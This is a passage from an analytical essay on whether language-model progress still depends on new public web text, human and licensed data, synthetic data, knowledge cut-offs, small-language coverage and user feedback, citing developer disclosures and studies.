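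According to Lambert, the need for human data varies by task. Models now write example answers better than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest problems. Academic studies find that AI judgments of preference do about as well as human ones, yet the leading developers still treat their human preference data as an advantage over rivals. People still have to establish the correct answers for tests.

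Training on synthetic data works, as Cai and colleagues showed with a few dozen worked solutions. However, the stronger model that wrote them had learned from human text, so this method passes existing skill from one model to another. The best model has no stronger model to learn from, except perhaps a larger one that its developer keeps private. It can still generate many solutions and keep those that pass a check, in which case the new information comes from the check. But it can't write a true account of a software update that nobody has recorded and that it can't test.

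### Work and writing that isn't public

AI companies can also rely less on the public web by buying text. Anthropic lists licensed datasets and printed texts it has acquired, and OpenAI has partnerships that can include access to unpublished archives. Both companies also get data from people they hire. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals on examples of real tasks from their jobs. Anthropic has workers hired through outside platforms choose between answers, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

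InstructGPT is still the best controlled result, but its contractors improved the model's behavior more than its knowledge. An accountant who writes out how to reconcile two sets of books may teach a current model something that no web page explains. Such data probably contributed to the jump in freelance work from 17.9% to 41.3%, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparison that would show this.

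All this makes models less dependent on public text but no less dependent on people. It grows with a developer's budget, not directly with the number of queries.

### What old text can't supply

General exams are a poor test of whether the decline of public text matters, because most of the knowledge they require was online years ago. A better test would require knowledge that old web crawls can't contain.

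Comparing an old crawl with a new one is difficult because removing duplicates can lower the quality of the older one. Penedo and colleagues worked backward from their newest crawl, removing from each older crawl any document that closely matched one they had already kept. In the oldest crawls, this removed up to 90% of the text. They then trained one model on what was left of a 2013 crawl and another on what they had removed from it. The remaining text produced the worse model and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages apparently stay online or get copied, so they appear in many crawls.

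A new crawl therefore consists largely of pages from older crawls, and a model trained on it may do well because of those pages. A fair test would compare pages first published before ChatGPT's release with pages first published since, in equal amounts and on the same subjects. FineWeb can't provide a good test because its crawls end in April 2024, before most of the growth in AI text. TiC-LM's result is about what models forget, not whether they learn less from recent pages.

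Google's Gemini models come close to a natural experiment. Google gives January 2025 as the knowledge cut-off for Gemini 3 Pro, meaning the date after which the model has little or no training text. Later models in the family, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash, build on Gemini 3 Pro, so any improvements over it may have come without much newer web text. Google says it may update models after the cut-off, so the amount of newer text is unknown. The cut-off also has a drawback, since a model of this kind can't answer from memory a question about a software library released in 2026.

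Other developers work to avoid such a gap. The cut-off for Fable 5.1 is June 2026, less than three months before its release, and some of the data for GPT-6 Astra dates from within a month of its launch. Recent text is evidently still useful to these developers, at least for keeping their models up to date with the news.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, suggest that a model's skills can improve without its stored knowledge improving. Compared with Mythos 5, the model improved most at scientific and engineering work on a computer and at long professional tasks. On factual questions answered from memory, it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. I would expect this pattern if recent training consisted mostly of tasks with checkable outcomes. I wouldn't rely on it heavily,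 since it concerns only two models and part of the result comes from the newer model guessing more often.

Small languages, like new software, have little old text to fall back on. The collection behind *EngGPT2* has about 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, an average of under 3 billion each. FineWeb has 5,000 times that average, nearly all of it in English. Most of the languages have far less than the average, since a few big ones such as German and Spanish take up much of the total. OpenAI generates synthetic data for languages where real data is scarce, and Anthropic deliberately includes Basque and Breton, but Anthropic says the quality of Claude's output still varies by language. Scores in the same small language from a series of models, with known amounts of text in that language, would be much better evidence of decoupling than another record score on an exam in English.

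### How much of the progress came from users?

If a model improves without new public text, user feedback may not be the cause, because automatic checks, synthetic data and hired experts could produce the same rise in scores without any feedback from users.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined six developers and found that all of them train on users' chats by default. But a chat can enter training as text to imitate, as a prompt for the model to practise on, or as a judgement of an answer, and only the last is feedback. A "yes" on the EU form can refer to any of the three. Anthropic comes closest to specifying feedback. It says it may train on chats that users report with thumbs and feedback buttons, but not how many such chats there are, whether the thumbs serve as a reward, or whether they have improved its models. OpenAI and Google disclose nothing more about feedback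 in their summaries. Google's "human-preference data" could come from users, paid annotators or both.

Anthropic's 2025 change to its policy on training with user chats presumably gave it much more data, but Claude's scores can't show how much the extra chats helped. The company trained Claude 4 on chats only from users who had opted in, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. From September 25, 2025, it could train on chats unless users opted out, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Claude improved both before and after the change, and other inputs to training changed too.

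Some developers have built working models without feedback from their own users. Maynard notes that the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3, three open models from Europe and the company Hugging Face, report using no user data. These models don't compete at the frontier, so they don't show that feedback is useless there. A model trained on another company's synthetic text may also learn indirectly from the feedback of that company's users.

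The live experiments that isolate the effect of learning from users' reactions found modest changes. Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot more cheerful and somewhat less helpful, and training on users' reactions to Cursor's edits led them to keep about 2% more of those edits. Neither company reported a gain on a test like Humanity's Last Exam. To show that feedback caused part of the rise in scores on that exam, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they learn from users' reactions, then test both on questions that most of those users couldn't have graded.
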